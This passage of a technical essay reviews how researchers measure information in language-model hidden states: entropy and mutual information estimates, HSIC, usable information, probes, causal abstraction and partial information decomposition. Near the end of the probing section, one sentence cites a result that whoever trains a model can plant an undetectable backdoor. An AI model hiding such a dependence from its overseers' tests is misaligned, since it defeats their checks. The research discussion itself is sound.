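A fall in complexity can even mean that the states depend more on the rest of the prompt. The information about the current token is the overall entropy of the states minus the entropy among states that share that token. If a model learns to represent "bank" differently in texts about rivers and money, the states for "bank" spread out, and the information about the token can fall. This fits the study's finding that models tended to do better on benchmarks when they devoted a smaller share of their information to the current token and a larger share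 to the tokens just before it. The "forgetting" in the title therefore refers to the coarse directions of the states rather than a loss of information about the prompt.

The researchers compared 47 open models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity (current token) | −0.38 |
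| Expressivity (next token) | 0.08 |
| Optimality (ratio of the two) | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information, in the last row, is how much information the states carried about which of two replies to the same prompt raters had preferred. The correlation of 0.76 is high, but raters often preferred the more correct reply, and a model that separates right answers from wrong ones will probably also score well on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores on a benchmark for following precise instructions had a correlation of 0.39 with preference information and almost none with optimality (0.07).

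Models from the same family also share data and design, so 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent ones would. Conklin and colleagues suggest using optimality to decide when to stop training or which saved copy of the model to keep, but they leave testing this to future work.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, trained a small network to convert hidden states into lists of zeros and ones and to reconstruct the states from them. They estimated the entropy of the states by adding up the entropies of the binary units. In Llama 3.2-1B, measured on 262,144 sentences, this entropy rose with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off, at a higher value in deeper layers. The researchers infer that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts information beyond it.

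In a classification task, the entropy fell when the prompt contained more worked examples. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that examples help by removing irrelevant information. But prompts with more examples can differ in more ways, and an injective model's states preserve all those differences. The fall more likely means that the states became more alike in the features the autoencoder retained. Adding up the units' separate entropies also overstates their joint entropy by their total correlation. Cho and colleagues penalise correlations between pairs of units, which reduces the total correlation but may not remove it.

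### Information peaks in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, looked for the steps at which the model's hidden state depends most on the correct answer. They gave six models competition mathematics problems and recorded the last layer's state at each generated token. They then gave each model the text of the correct answer, recorded the resulting state, and computed the dependence between that state and the state at each token.

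The dependence was usually low and steady, with occasional sharp peaks. Qian and colleagues count a step as a peak if its value exceeds the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. Peaks made up 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, depending on the model. Values from a bell curve would exceed the threshold about 0.35% of the time, so the lower figure is unremarkable. When the researchers decoded the states at the peaks into words, they often got "So", "Hmm", "Wait" or similar expressions.

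The title refers to mutual information, but the researchers computed a substitute, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It asks whether samples with similar states also have similar answers. A Gaussian function of distance scores the similarity of each pair of samples, from 1 for identical samples down towards 0 for distant ones. If K holds the scores for the states, L holds those for the answers, and C is a matrix that subtracts the averages, then

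HSIC = tr(K C L C) / (n − 1)²,

where n is the number of samples and tr adds up the diagonal entries. With unlimited data and Gaussian scores, HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent. It has no unit such as bits, however, and its value depends on the width of the Gaussian function, which Qian and colleagues chose by a search between 50 and 400.

Their paper doesn't define what counts as a sample. The 100 problems they drew could be the samples, but they plot a separate curve for each problem. Each problem has only one state and one answer at each step, so n would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero. The samples might instead be the coordinates of the two states. The statistic would then compare two lists of numbers within one problem, so it wouldn't measure whether states vary with answers across problems.

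The size of the peaks is also hard to interpret. The similarity scores all lie between 0 and 1, so the formula can't give more than 1, but the reported averages for models built on Qwen, one of the two base families in the comparison, range from 1.3 to 4.0. These values must come from a different formula or scaling.

If the states are lossless, the peaks can't be peaks in true mutual information. A mathematics problem determines its correct answer, so a lossless state contains the maximum information about the answer from the first step. Qian and colleagues prove that more information about the answer allows a lower error rate, but their upper limit on errors applies to the best possible method of predicting the answer from the states. With lossless states, that limit would be zero even for an untrained model that gets every answer wrong.

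Their experiment on the words is more informative. They set the probability of generating the words found at peaks to zero, and accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell substantially. Blocking the same number of other tokens at random had little effect. The decline was uneven, partly because the models used substitutes, such as "But wait" for "Wait". This is good evidence that the models need such words to reason well. It doesn't confirm that the states at those steps are especially informative, since words like "So" and "Let" may matter only because they are common and begin new steps. The random comparison doesn't rule this out, because a random choice from a large vocabulary would mostly block tokens that the model rarely uses in mathematics.

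### How far ahead a model plans

Mutual information between two internal states can also show whether a model's early computation is related to its later outputs. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on artificial tasks and compared the models' internal states as they processed a prompt with their states as they generated later tokens.

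The researchers first trained an autoencoder to compress each group of states into a single code from a fixed list, from which another network could roughly reconstruct the states. One code summarised the model's processing of the whole prompt, and another the last layer's state just before a particular token. They counted how often each pair of codes occurred together, computed the mutual information from these frequencies, and divided it by the largest value in the same experiment.

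In one task, the model had to continue sentences from an artificial grammar. The mutual information between the prompt's code and the code for a later decision fell to about one-fifth of its initial value by the tenth token ahead. In the other task, the prompt listed the connections in a network of points, and the model had to write a path from a start to a goal. The mutual information stayed high for later points on the path, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first. This could mean that the model works backwards from the goal, or that the connections leave less uncertainty about the last step.

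Each path-finding prompt contained two correct paths and one decoy that shared no intermediate points. When the model gave one correct path, the code for its processing of the prompt had 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. For a model trained to predict several tokens at once, the ratios were 6.3 on the shorter paths and 1.8 on the longer ones.

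The comparison with a decoy makes this result more convincing than a single value would be. The prompt lists the connections of all three paths, so states that lose no information about the prompt contain all of them. The ratio shows that an unused correct path has more influence than a decoy on the features that remain after the states are compressed into a code, but not that the model compared the two correct paths before choosing one.

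### Comparisons under one fixed procedure

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use their values only for comparisons within one setting. They note that the information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of codes, which the researcher chooses, and that compression discards an unknown part of the original states. Methods that use bins, added noise or random directions have the same limitations. For example, a value of 0.15 on Conklin and colleagues' scale is meaningful only with their 100 directions and their choice of ε.

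Such values can still show whether a model's states have become easier or harder to tell apart at that resolution, if a researcher runs two saved versions of the model on the same prompts and uses the same layers and estimator. If the prompts also changed, the researcher couldn't tell whether a difference came from the model or the inputs. The researcher should also keep any trained encoder fixed, or retrain it several times to see how much retraining alone changes the values.

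Repeating the comparison with other settings is also worthwhile, because some results depend on them. Conklin and colleagues still found the two phases in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model when they used 50 directions instead of 100 and when they replaced the web text with two other datasets. But the ReLU results of Lorenzen and colleagues differed qualitatively between 30 and 100 bins.

Comparisons between different models are less reliable, even with the same prompts and settings. Two networks can give the same outputs but different information values once a researcher adds noise, as in the earlier rescaling example. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks with this property.

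## Does the measure catch nonlinear dependence?

Mutual information detects any kind of dependence, but it is hard to estimate, so researchers often compute simpler quantities. Many of these detect only some kinds of dependence.

Suppose the stimulus S is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a unit outputs its square, X = S². The unit registers whether a signal is present and ignores its sign. There is no noise, so the mutual information is the entropy of X, which is 0 a third of the time and 1 otherwise:

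I(S;X) = H(X) = (1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.918 bits.

S and S × X, which equals S³, both average 0, so the covariance of S and X is zero. Their correlation is therefore zero, and the best straight line for predicting X from S is flat. The formula for the mutual information between two Gaussian variables, −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), gives 0 bits when the correlation ρ is zero.

A curve would predict X from S perfectly, but it wouldn't help predict S from X, because S averages 0 whether X, the unit's value, is 0 or 1, and only the spread of S changes. Bowsher and Voliotis (2014), in *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error*, point out that mutual information also captures this kind of dependence.

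Mutual information can also reveal dependence that correlation misses in real data. In *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*, Foster and Grassberger (2010) compared the activity of the gene BCL6 with that of 12,599 other genes in human immune cells under 336 conditions. Two of the genes had an absolute rank correlation with BCL6 below 0.1, but their estimated mutual information with it was above 0.3 nats (0.43 bits). The data seemed to mix two populations of cells, and BCL6 was clearly correlated with both genes in one of them. A set of prompts that mixes code and prose could similarly hide a unit's dependence on a feature from rank correlation.

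### When the Gaussian formula is a lower bound

The Gaussian formula can still be useful, because under one condition it never overstates the mutual information. Suppose S has a Gaussian distribution with variance σ², while X can depend on it in any way. The argument has three steps:

1. The differential entropy of S is exactly ½ log₂(2πe σ²).
2. The best straight-line prediction of S from X leaves an error with variance σ²(1 − ρ²). No distribution with a given variance has a higher entropy than the Gaussian, so the uncertainty about S that remains once X is known is at most ½ log₂(2πe σ²(1 − ρ²)).
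3. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives I(S;X) ≥ −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

Bowsher and Voliotis prove a general version for lists of variables. Mutual information is symmetric, so the result holds if either S or X is Gaussian.

If neither S nor X is Gaussian, the formula can give far too high a value. The 2004 paper that introduced the KSG estimator claimed that the formula was a lower bound for all distributions. Foster and Grassberger later corrected this mistake. In a simplified version of their counterexample, S and X are both 1 in 99% of cases and both 0 in the rest. The correlation is 1, so the formula gives infinite information, but the true value is 0.08 bits because S hardly varies.

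One suggestion for continuous variables is to replace each value with its rank in the sample. This makes both distributions uniform without changing the mutual information, so a different lower bound applies. For example, a rank correlation of 0.90 implies mutual information of at least 0.76 nats (1.10 bits).

Mutual information can be arbitrarily far above a lower bound computed from the correlation. If S is Gaussian with mean zero and X = S², the correlation is zero but the mutual information is infinite.

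Neuroscientists have measured the gap in real neurons. A common technique, linear reconstruction, starts by presenting a random stimulus with a Gaussian distribution. As *Identifying Temporal Codes in Spontaneously Active Sensory Neurons* describes, the researcher then estimates the stimulus from the spikes with a linear filter. In effect, the filter replaces every spike with the same waveform and adds the waveforms up. Applying the Gaussian formula at each frequency f gives a lower bound on the information rate,

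R ≥ −∫ log₂(1 − C(f)) df,

where C(f), the coherence, is the squared correlation between stimulus and response at that frequency.

In *Temporal Encoding in a Nervous System*, Aldworth, Dimitrov and colleagues (2011) compared the bound from linear reconstruction with a version of the direct method that Strong and colleagues used on fly neurons. They recorded from 40 cricket neurons that detect air movement. In almost all of them, linear reconstruction missed more than half of the information.

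One reason is that the filter treats each spike separately. When two spikes came within about 8 ms of each other, the air movement before them differed from the sum of two single-spike waveforms. The filter also assumes a fixed delay between stimulus and spike. The gap tended to be larger in neurons whose delay varied more across stimuli (correlation 0.54).

Researchers can choose a Gaussian stimulus for an experiment, but they can't make the prompts of a deployed language model Gaussian. Unless the activations happen to be Gaussian, an estimate computed from correlations could be higher or lower than the true mutual information.

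### A kernel measure of dependence

The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Qian and colleagues used in place of mutual information for reasoning models, can detect dependence of any shape. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced it. HSIC uses a kernel, a function k(s,s′) that scores how similar two values are. The kernel's score equals the result of converting each value into a list of features, multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up the products. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between each feature of S and each feature of X.

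The linear kernel k(s,s′) = ss′ has only one feature, the value itself, so HSIC with this kernel is the squared covariance of S and X. In the example X = S², that covariance is zero. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) notes that with this kernel HSIC tests only for linear relationships. Adding s² to the features of S raises HSIC to (2/9)², or about 0.05, because the covariance between S² and X is 2/9.

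The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(s − s′)²/w²), has infinitely many features, based on every power of s. It is "characteristic", which means that two distributions with the same average features must be identical. Gretton (2015), in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, describes HSIC as a distance between the average features of the joint distribution p(s,x) and those of the product p(s)p(x). If the distance is zero and the features identify the distributions, the two distributions are the same, so S and X are independent. Gretton shows that HSIC is a complete test of independence if the kernel on S and the kernel on X are each characteristic.

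Gaussian kernels are characteristic at any width w, and *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) gives another characteristic kernel built from ordinary distances. With kernels that are not characteristic, HSIC can be zero for dependent variables, as *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection* (2024) points out.

The table gives the exact value of HSIC for X = S² with four choices of kernel, using the same kernel for S and X. The last column gives centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular way to compare layers of neural networks. CKA is HSIC divided by the geometric mean of the HSIC of S with itself and the HSIC of X with itself, so it lies between 0 and 1.

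| Kernel | HSIC | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, w = 0.1 | 0.148 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian, w = 1 | 0.048 | 0.46 |
| Gaussian, w = 10 | 0.0000003 | 0.005 |

The mutual information is 0.918 bits in every row. With w = 10, all three stimuli have nearly the same similarity scores, and the kernel behaves almost like the linear one. HSIC is still above zero, but in a finite sample it would be hard to distinguish from chance. Multiplying the activations and the stimulus by ten without changing w has the same effect as dividing w by ten, so HSIC also depends on the units of measurement.

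HSIC is therefore better for testing whether dependence exists than for measuring how much there is. Its arbitrary scale doesn't matter in a permutation test, but a badly chosen kernel width can still make the test miss real dependence.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information itself. They specify a family V of predictors, such as all linear ones, and measure how much the internal state helps the best predictor in that family. For a feature F of the input, the usable information, or V-information, is

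I_V(X → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F|X).

Each predictor f in the family V takes a state x and outputs a probability for every value of F. H_V(F|X) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](F) that any predictor in V can achieve, where f[x](F) is the probability it gives to the correct value. H_V(F) is the lowest average without access to the state. V must allow predictors to ignore the state, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every predictor, the best one outputs the true probabilities, and usable information equals mutual information.

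A two-layer network shows how the two quantities differ. The first layer copies the stimulus S from the earlier example, and the second computes S². Let F indicate whether S is non-zero. Both layers determine F, so each has 0.918 bits of mutual information with it.

Now let V be logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. In the first layer, F is true at −1 and 1 and false at 0. A weight that improves the prediction at 1 worsens it at −1, so the best weight is zero and the usable information is zero. In the second layer, F is true at 1 and false at 0, so logistic regression can predict F as accurately as we like, and the usable information is 0.918 bits.

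Usable information can therefore rise from layer to layer, which the data processing inequality forbids for mutual information. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a network's layers are meant to make features easier to predict. An image's pixels contain all the information about what it shows, but a linear predictor can do much better with a trained network's later layers than with the pixels.

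Encryption is an extreme example. In RSA, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the private key can easily decrypt it. With unlimited computing power, someone could work out the message from the encrypted text and the public key, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the message's topic as the message does. But its usable information for any ordinary language-processing program is close to zero until someone decrypts it. Likewise, a hidden state that contained an encrypted copy of the prompt would have the maximum mutual information with the prompt but almost no usable information about it.

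Usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. It can be easy to predict an encrypted text from a message but practically impossible to do the reverse, even though the mutual information is the same in both directions.

Some familiar measures are special cases of usable information. If the predictors output a Gaussian with variance ½ and a mean that is linear in the state, usable information in nats equals R² times the variance of the target, where R² is the share of variance that linear regression explains. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue that CKA and several other measures of similarity between layers also estimate usable information, each with its own implied family of predictors.

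A restricted family also makes estimation easier. For linear predictors with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. If the states and targets are vectors of length at most 1, then by their formula the error with a million samples is at most about 0.04 nats, with 98% probability. This limit doesn't depend on how many activations the layer has. It applies only to the error in estimating usable information, which can itself be far below the mutual information.

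### Probes and the sentence they read

Researchers who study language models often measure usable information without calling it that. They train a probe, a small model that predicts a feature, such as a word's part of speech, from the language model's hidden states. If the probe is a logistic regression, the feature's entropy minus the probe's average loss on new data estimates the linearly usable information.

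Many researchers prefer simple probes, on the grounds that a complex one might learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the states. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against this. They take the aim of probing to be estimating the mutual information I(F;X), for which any probe gives a lower bound:

I(F;X) ≥ H(F) − (the probe's average loss).

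The gap between the bound and the true mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's predictions. A more accurate probe narrows this gap, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex.

Pimentel and colleagues study BERT, a 2018 language model that computes a hidden state for every word of a sentence. If different sentences always lead to different states, the states contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. They conclude that a perfect probe would provide insight into the language but not into the states.

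They assumed that all the states were different. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved this for the last-token states of decoder-only transformers. An unrestricted probe would give the same result at every layer with distinct states, even in a network with random weights.

Their experiments show how far a real probe is from an unrestricted one. They trained probes on BERT and, for comparison, on fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. For English, the entropy of the part-of-speech tags was 3.61 bits. The BERT probe reduced the uncertainty to 0.23 bits, and the fastText probe reduced it to 0.39.

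For Turkish, the fastText probe did better, leaving 0.23 bits of uncertainty against 0.36 for the BERT probe. BERT came out ahead in only five of the 11 languages. The true mutual information can't be higher for fastText, because a BERT state that is unique to its sentence and position also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the impossible results to training on limited data. They therefore measured how much information their training procedure could extract from the available examples.

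They accept that a better question might be how easy a feature is to extract. The number of layers in a probe doesn't measure this, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function if the layer is wide enough. They mention Xu and colleagues' framework as a possible solution. It defines ease of extraction precisely, but someone still has to choose the family of predictors.

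Researchers have proposed several ways to make that choice less arbitrary. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang suggested also training the probe on a control task, in which each word has a random but fixed label. A probe that does well on this task can memorise labels, so its success on the real task is less impressive. They recommend probes that score much higher on the real task than on the control task. Pimentel and colleagues object that this penalises memorisation, which they consider an important part of knowing a language. They also object that a fixed label removes the ambiguity of words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb.

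Other proposals are to report a probe's accuracy alongside its complexity, or to count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states, including the extra bits needed because the probe must be learned. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reviews these proposals and concludes that the debate was never resolved.

### Too narrow or too wide

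A narrow family of probes misses nonlinear codes, as logistic regression did in the first layer of the two-layer network. An unrestricted family recovers every feature of the prompt from any layer that gives different prompts different hidden states. For families in between, the result depends on the family's size. Almudévar and Ortega find the same dependence when comparing two sets of hidden states, which can appear different with a restricted predictor and identical with a more flexible one.

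The best argument for linear probes is that a network's units start by taking weighted sums, so the next layer can easily use a feature that is linearly available. But the network then applies nonlinear functions, often through dozens more layers. It can therefore extract features that no linear probe would find, just as the second layer of the example computes S² from S.

Sutter and colleagues show that the same problem affects causal abstraction, a popular method in which the researcher changes the hidden states and checks that the output changes as expected. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be using and looks for a map between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's variables. To test the map, the researcher runs the network on one input but replaces part of its hidden state, as translated by the map, with the corresponding part from another input. If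 the algorithm is right, the network's output should match the algorithm's output after the same replacement.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves the task passes this test on every network that solves it. The proof makes a few further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as prompts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs apart.
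- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The argument about probes also assumes that layers map different inputs to different states. If no information about the input is lost, a sufficiently complex map can rearrange the state to fit any algorithm.

The experiments also included networks that couldn't do the task at all. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and then says that one gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first checks the order in which the names appear. In tests on Pythia language models of various sizes, a nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly even when the models had random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map achieved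 near-perfect scores throughout training. Linear maps' scores followed the model's own performance much more closely and became nearly perfect only at the end of training.

These results seem to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

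The nonlinear map scored low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. It had apparently learned facts about particular names, so its perfect score on familiar names was poor evidence that the network used the algorithm.

A researcher could test probes the same way, by training linear and nonlinear probes of several sizes, testing them on new topics or vocabulary, and repeating the procedure on a network with random weights. If a nonlinear probe does equally well on the random network, training the model may not have made the feature any easier to extract. The dependence would still be real, since a random network's states also depend on the prompt. If all the probes fail, the feature may still be present in a form that none of them can read. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under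 standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a dependence on its input that no efficient test will find. For tests with full access to the weights, the proof covers only certain simple types of model.

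## Does it catch dependence spread over many units or inputs?

A hidden state can carry information about a prompt that no single unit carries. Suppose half of a model's prompts are in French, half are polite, and the two features are independent. Unit 1 outputs 1 for French prompts and 0 otherwise. Unit 2 outputs 1 for prompts with exactly one of the two features (an exclusive-or) and 0 otherwise. Neither unit alone gives any information about whether a prompt is polite, but the two together determine it, because their outputs differ for every polite prompt and match for every impolite one.

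### Parity among units and among inputs

Write S for politeness and X₁ and X₂ for the two units. Then S = X₁ ⊕ X₂, and

I(S;X₁) = I(S;X₂) = 0 bits, but I(S;X₁,X₂) = 1 bit.

*Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) uses the same construction to show that three variables can be dependent even when every pair of them is independent.

Unit 2 also shows how dependence can involve several inputs at once. Its mutual information with politeness is 0 bits, and so is its mutual information with French, yet the two features determine it completely. The bit appears in the conditional information, which is the average information about one feature once the other is known. If F is 1 for French prompts,

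I(X₂;S|F) = H(X₂|F) − H(X₂|S,F) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The unit outputs 0 for polite French prompts and 1 for impolite ones. It does the opposite for other prompts, so the two patterns cancel when a researcher pools all the prompts.

Someone who can write the prompts can look for this dependence directly by changing only a prompt's politeness, which flips unit 2 every time. The check works even for a unit that computes the parity of a hundred features (whether an odd number of them are present), because changing any one feature flips the result. However, prompts collected from users rarely include pairs that differ in only one feature.

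The cancellation is exact only when the features are evenly balanced. If only a tenth of the prompts are French, unit 2 matches politeness nine times in ten and carries 0.53 bits about it. Real features are seldom evenly balanced, so single units will often carry some information about them. The amount shrinks as more features are combined. If a unit computes the parity of politeness and nine other independent features, each present in a tenth of the prompts, it carries only 0.013 bits about politeness.

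Parity extends to any number of units. Let S be 1 when an odd number of n fair, independent units output 1, and 0 otherwise. If any one unit's value is unknown, S is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so any n − 1 units have 0 bits of mutual information with S, while all n together have 1 bit.

To find such a group, a researcher would have to test the right set of units. A layer of 4,096 activations contains 8.4 million pairs, 11.4 billion triples and about 3.6 × 10²⁹ groups of ten. Even if the researcher tested only the triples, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 570 million of them by chance.

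Testing the whole layer at once avoids searching over groups of units, but mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Moreover, in an injective network the true value is H(S) regardless of how the units represent S. A linear probe on the whole layer is practical, but it misses parity. S has zero correlation with each unit, so logistic regression does best by setting every weight to zero.

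### Weak signals and shared noise

Dependence can also be spread across many units that each carry a little information. Suppose 1,000 units each match the same fair coin flip 55% of the time and make their errors independently. One unit carries 0.007 bits, and a researcher would need about 800 samples to have a good chance of distinguishing it from a useless unit. A majority vote of all 1,000 units carries more than 0.99 bits. Unlike with parity, a linear probe can easily recover the coin flip from these units.

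The vote works so well only because the errors are independent. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, review what happens when neurons share their noise. In the simplest model, N identical neurons each fire with probability p_A for one stimulus and p_B for another. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the squared difference in the average number of active neurons with the variance of that number across repeats:

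SNR = N(p_A − p_B)² / ([1 + (N − 1)c] p(1 − p))

Here p lies between p_A and p_B, and c is the correlation between two neurons' responses to repeats of the same stimulus. The ratio grows in proportion to the number of neurons when c = 0, but levels off when c = 0.1, which is typical of the cortex and the retina. In their example, the ratio is 9 for 100 correlated neurons, compared with 100 for independent ones, and only 10 for 1,000 correlated neurons, compared with 1,000 for independent ones.

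By the same formula, if the noise correlation were 0.1, 1,000 of the weak units above would identify the coin flip only about 62% of the time, assuming the number of active units roughly follows a bell curve. Adding more units would hardly help.

Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke describe mixed populations in which the detailed structure of correlated noise leaves the information intact or increases it. The French and polite example is an extreme case. For someone interested in politeness, a prompt's language acts as noise that scrambles unit 2, and unit 1 provides exactly the information needed to remove it. In a deterministic language model, all the "noise" around a feature likewise comes from the rest of the prompt.

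### Three tests of total correlation

Total correlation adds up the dependence among all the variables in a group, so it can detect dependence that involves many units, such as parity. If S is the exclusive-or of two fair, independent units, each of the three variables has 1 bit of entropy and together they have 2 bits. The total correlation is therefore 1 bit, the same as the information the two units together give about S. It stays at 1 bit when S is the parity of more units, but falls to zero if any one of them is left out of the group.

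This measure also counts dependence among the units themselves. If the stimulus S is a coin flip, ten units that each copy S score 10 bits, although together they carry only 1 bit about S. Two units that copy each other and ignore S score 1 bit, the same as in the parity case, so a positive value doesn't show that the units depend on S.

A low total correlation among the stimulus S and the units is more useful than a high one. Total correlation is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is the information the units carry about S, so a total of 0.1 bits means that they carry at most 0.1 bits about S. But anyone who can compute the total can also compute that term by itself. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, object that total correlation lumps all dependence together and gives no insight into its structure.

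### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer proposed splitting the information that two units carry about S into four parts. Redundancy (Red) is available from either unit. Unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) is available from only one of them, and synergy (Syn) only from both together. The parts add up as follows:

I(S;X₁) = Red + Un₁

I(S;X₂) = Red + Un₂

I(S;X₁,X₂) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

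The exclusive-or has 1 bit of synergy, and two copies of S have 1 bit of redundancy; in each case the other three parts are zero. In general there are three equations and four unknowns, so mutual information alone can't determine the parts. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives only the difference, Syn − Red.

Williams and Beer complete the system by defining redundancy. For each value s of the stimulus, they compute the specific information that a unit gives about that value:

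I(S=s;X) = Σ p(x|s) log₂ [p(s|x)/p(s)]

They take the smaller of the two units' results for each s and average over the stimuli. The result is called I_min.

One of their examples can be restated in terms of languages. Suppose prompts are equally likely to be in English, French or German, unit 1 is active only for French, and unit 2 is active only for German. Together the units identify the language, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of information, and each alone carries 0.918 bits. For an English prompt, either unit rules out one language and leaves two, which gives log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.585 bits. For a French prompt, unit 1 gives the full 1.585 bits and unit 2 gives 0.585. For a German prompt, these values are swapped. The smaller value is always 0.585 bits, so that is the redundancy, and the equations give a third of a bit for each unit's unique information and a third of a bit for synergy. The synergy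 arises because it takes both units to confirm that a prompt is English. Syn − Red is about −0.25 bits, so that difference alone would have hidden the synergy.

### The dispute over redundancy

Suppose unit 1 records whether a prompt is French, unit 2 records whether it is polite, and S is the pair of features. Each unit always provides 1 bit about the pair, so I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Critics soon objected that the units are independent and provide different bits, so each has 1 bit of unique information and nothing is redundant or synergistic.

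This case is harder than it looks because mutual information doesn't depend on how we label the values of S, as Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) explain in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. If we rename the four combinations A, B, C and D, S becomes a single variable with four values and no longer has two obvious halves that the units could carry information about. By the paper's count, researchers have proposed at least 19 approaches to the decomposition since 2010, with no consensus on which is best.

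No definition can satisfy everyone. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that Williams and Beer's axioms conflict with two other demands: that no part is ever negative, and that independent units have no redundancy when S is simply the list of their values. The counterexample is built on parity:

1. Take three fair units, each the exclusive-or of the other two, and let S be the list of all three values. S has 2 bits of entropy, because any two units determine the third.
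2. Any two units are independent, so the critics' demand sets the redundancy between them to zero.
3. Units 2 and 3 together determine unit 1. The redundancy between unit 1 and that pair is therefore everything unit 1 carries, which is 1 bit.
4. The same holds for unit 2 and for unit 3. These are three separate parts of 1 bit each, but the total is only 2 bits, so some other part must be negative.

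*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) concludes that the parts should no longer have to add up to the total. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, found a conflict that doesn't depend on the critics' demand. They proved that no decomposition can have all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: it is never negative, it doesn't change when we relabel the values, and it obeys a chain rule. For redundancy, the chain rule would mean that the redundancy about a two-part stimulus equals the redundancy about one part plus the redundancy about the other part once the first is known.

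A synergy value in bits therefore depends on the definition the researcher chose, and a result that holds under only one definition deserves little weight. Another obstacle is that the number of parts grows quickly, from 4 for two units to 18 for three and 166 for four. Williams and Beer put the number for eight units and a stimulus at more than 5 × 10²².

### O-information

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, avoid the choice by measuring only the balance between redundancy and synergy. They start from the dual total correlation, which is the joint entropy minus whatever entropy each variable has left once all the others are known:

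DTC(X₁,…,Xₙ) = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σ H(Xⱼ | all the others)

The O-information is the difference between the two kinds of total correlation:

Ω = TC − DTC

A positive Ω means redundancy dominates, and a negative Ω means synergy dominates. For binary variables, the highest value is n − 2, which occurs only when all n variables copy one fair coin flip. The lowest is 2 − n, which occurs only for parity. Ω is always zero for two variables, and for three it equals Red − Syn.

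An older measure, interaction information, also gives the balance between synergy and redundancy for three variables, but not for four. Williams and Beer showed that it is 1 bit both when the stimulus is the parity of three units and when each of three units copies the stimulus.

O-information shares a weakness with total correlation, because it also counts relationships among the units that have nothing to do with the stimulus. Subtracting the O-information of the units by themselves removes these and leaves

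I(S;X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σ I(S;Xⱼ | all the other units).

This is the total information about the stimulus minus what each unit adds when all the others are already known. The table gives the measures in bits for six cases. The last column gives the O-information after the subtraction.

| Arrangement | Information about S | Total correlation | Ω | Ω due to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S is the exclusive-or of two units | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
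| S is the parity of ten units | 1 | 1 | −9 | −9 |
| Ten units copy S | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Two units copy each other, unrelated to S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three units are in parity with one another, unrelated to S | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| S has two bits: two units copy one, and the other is the exclusive-or of two more units | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

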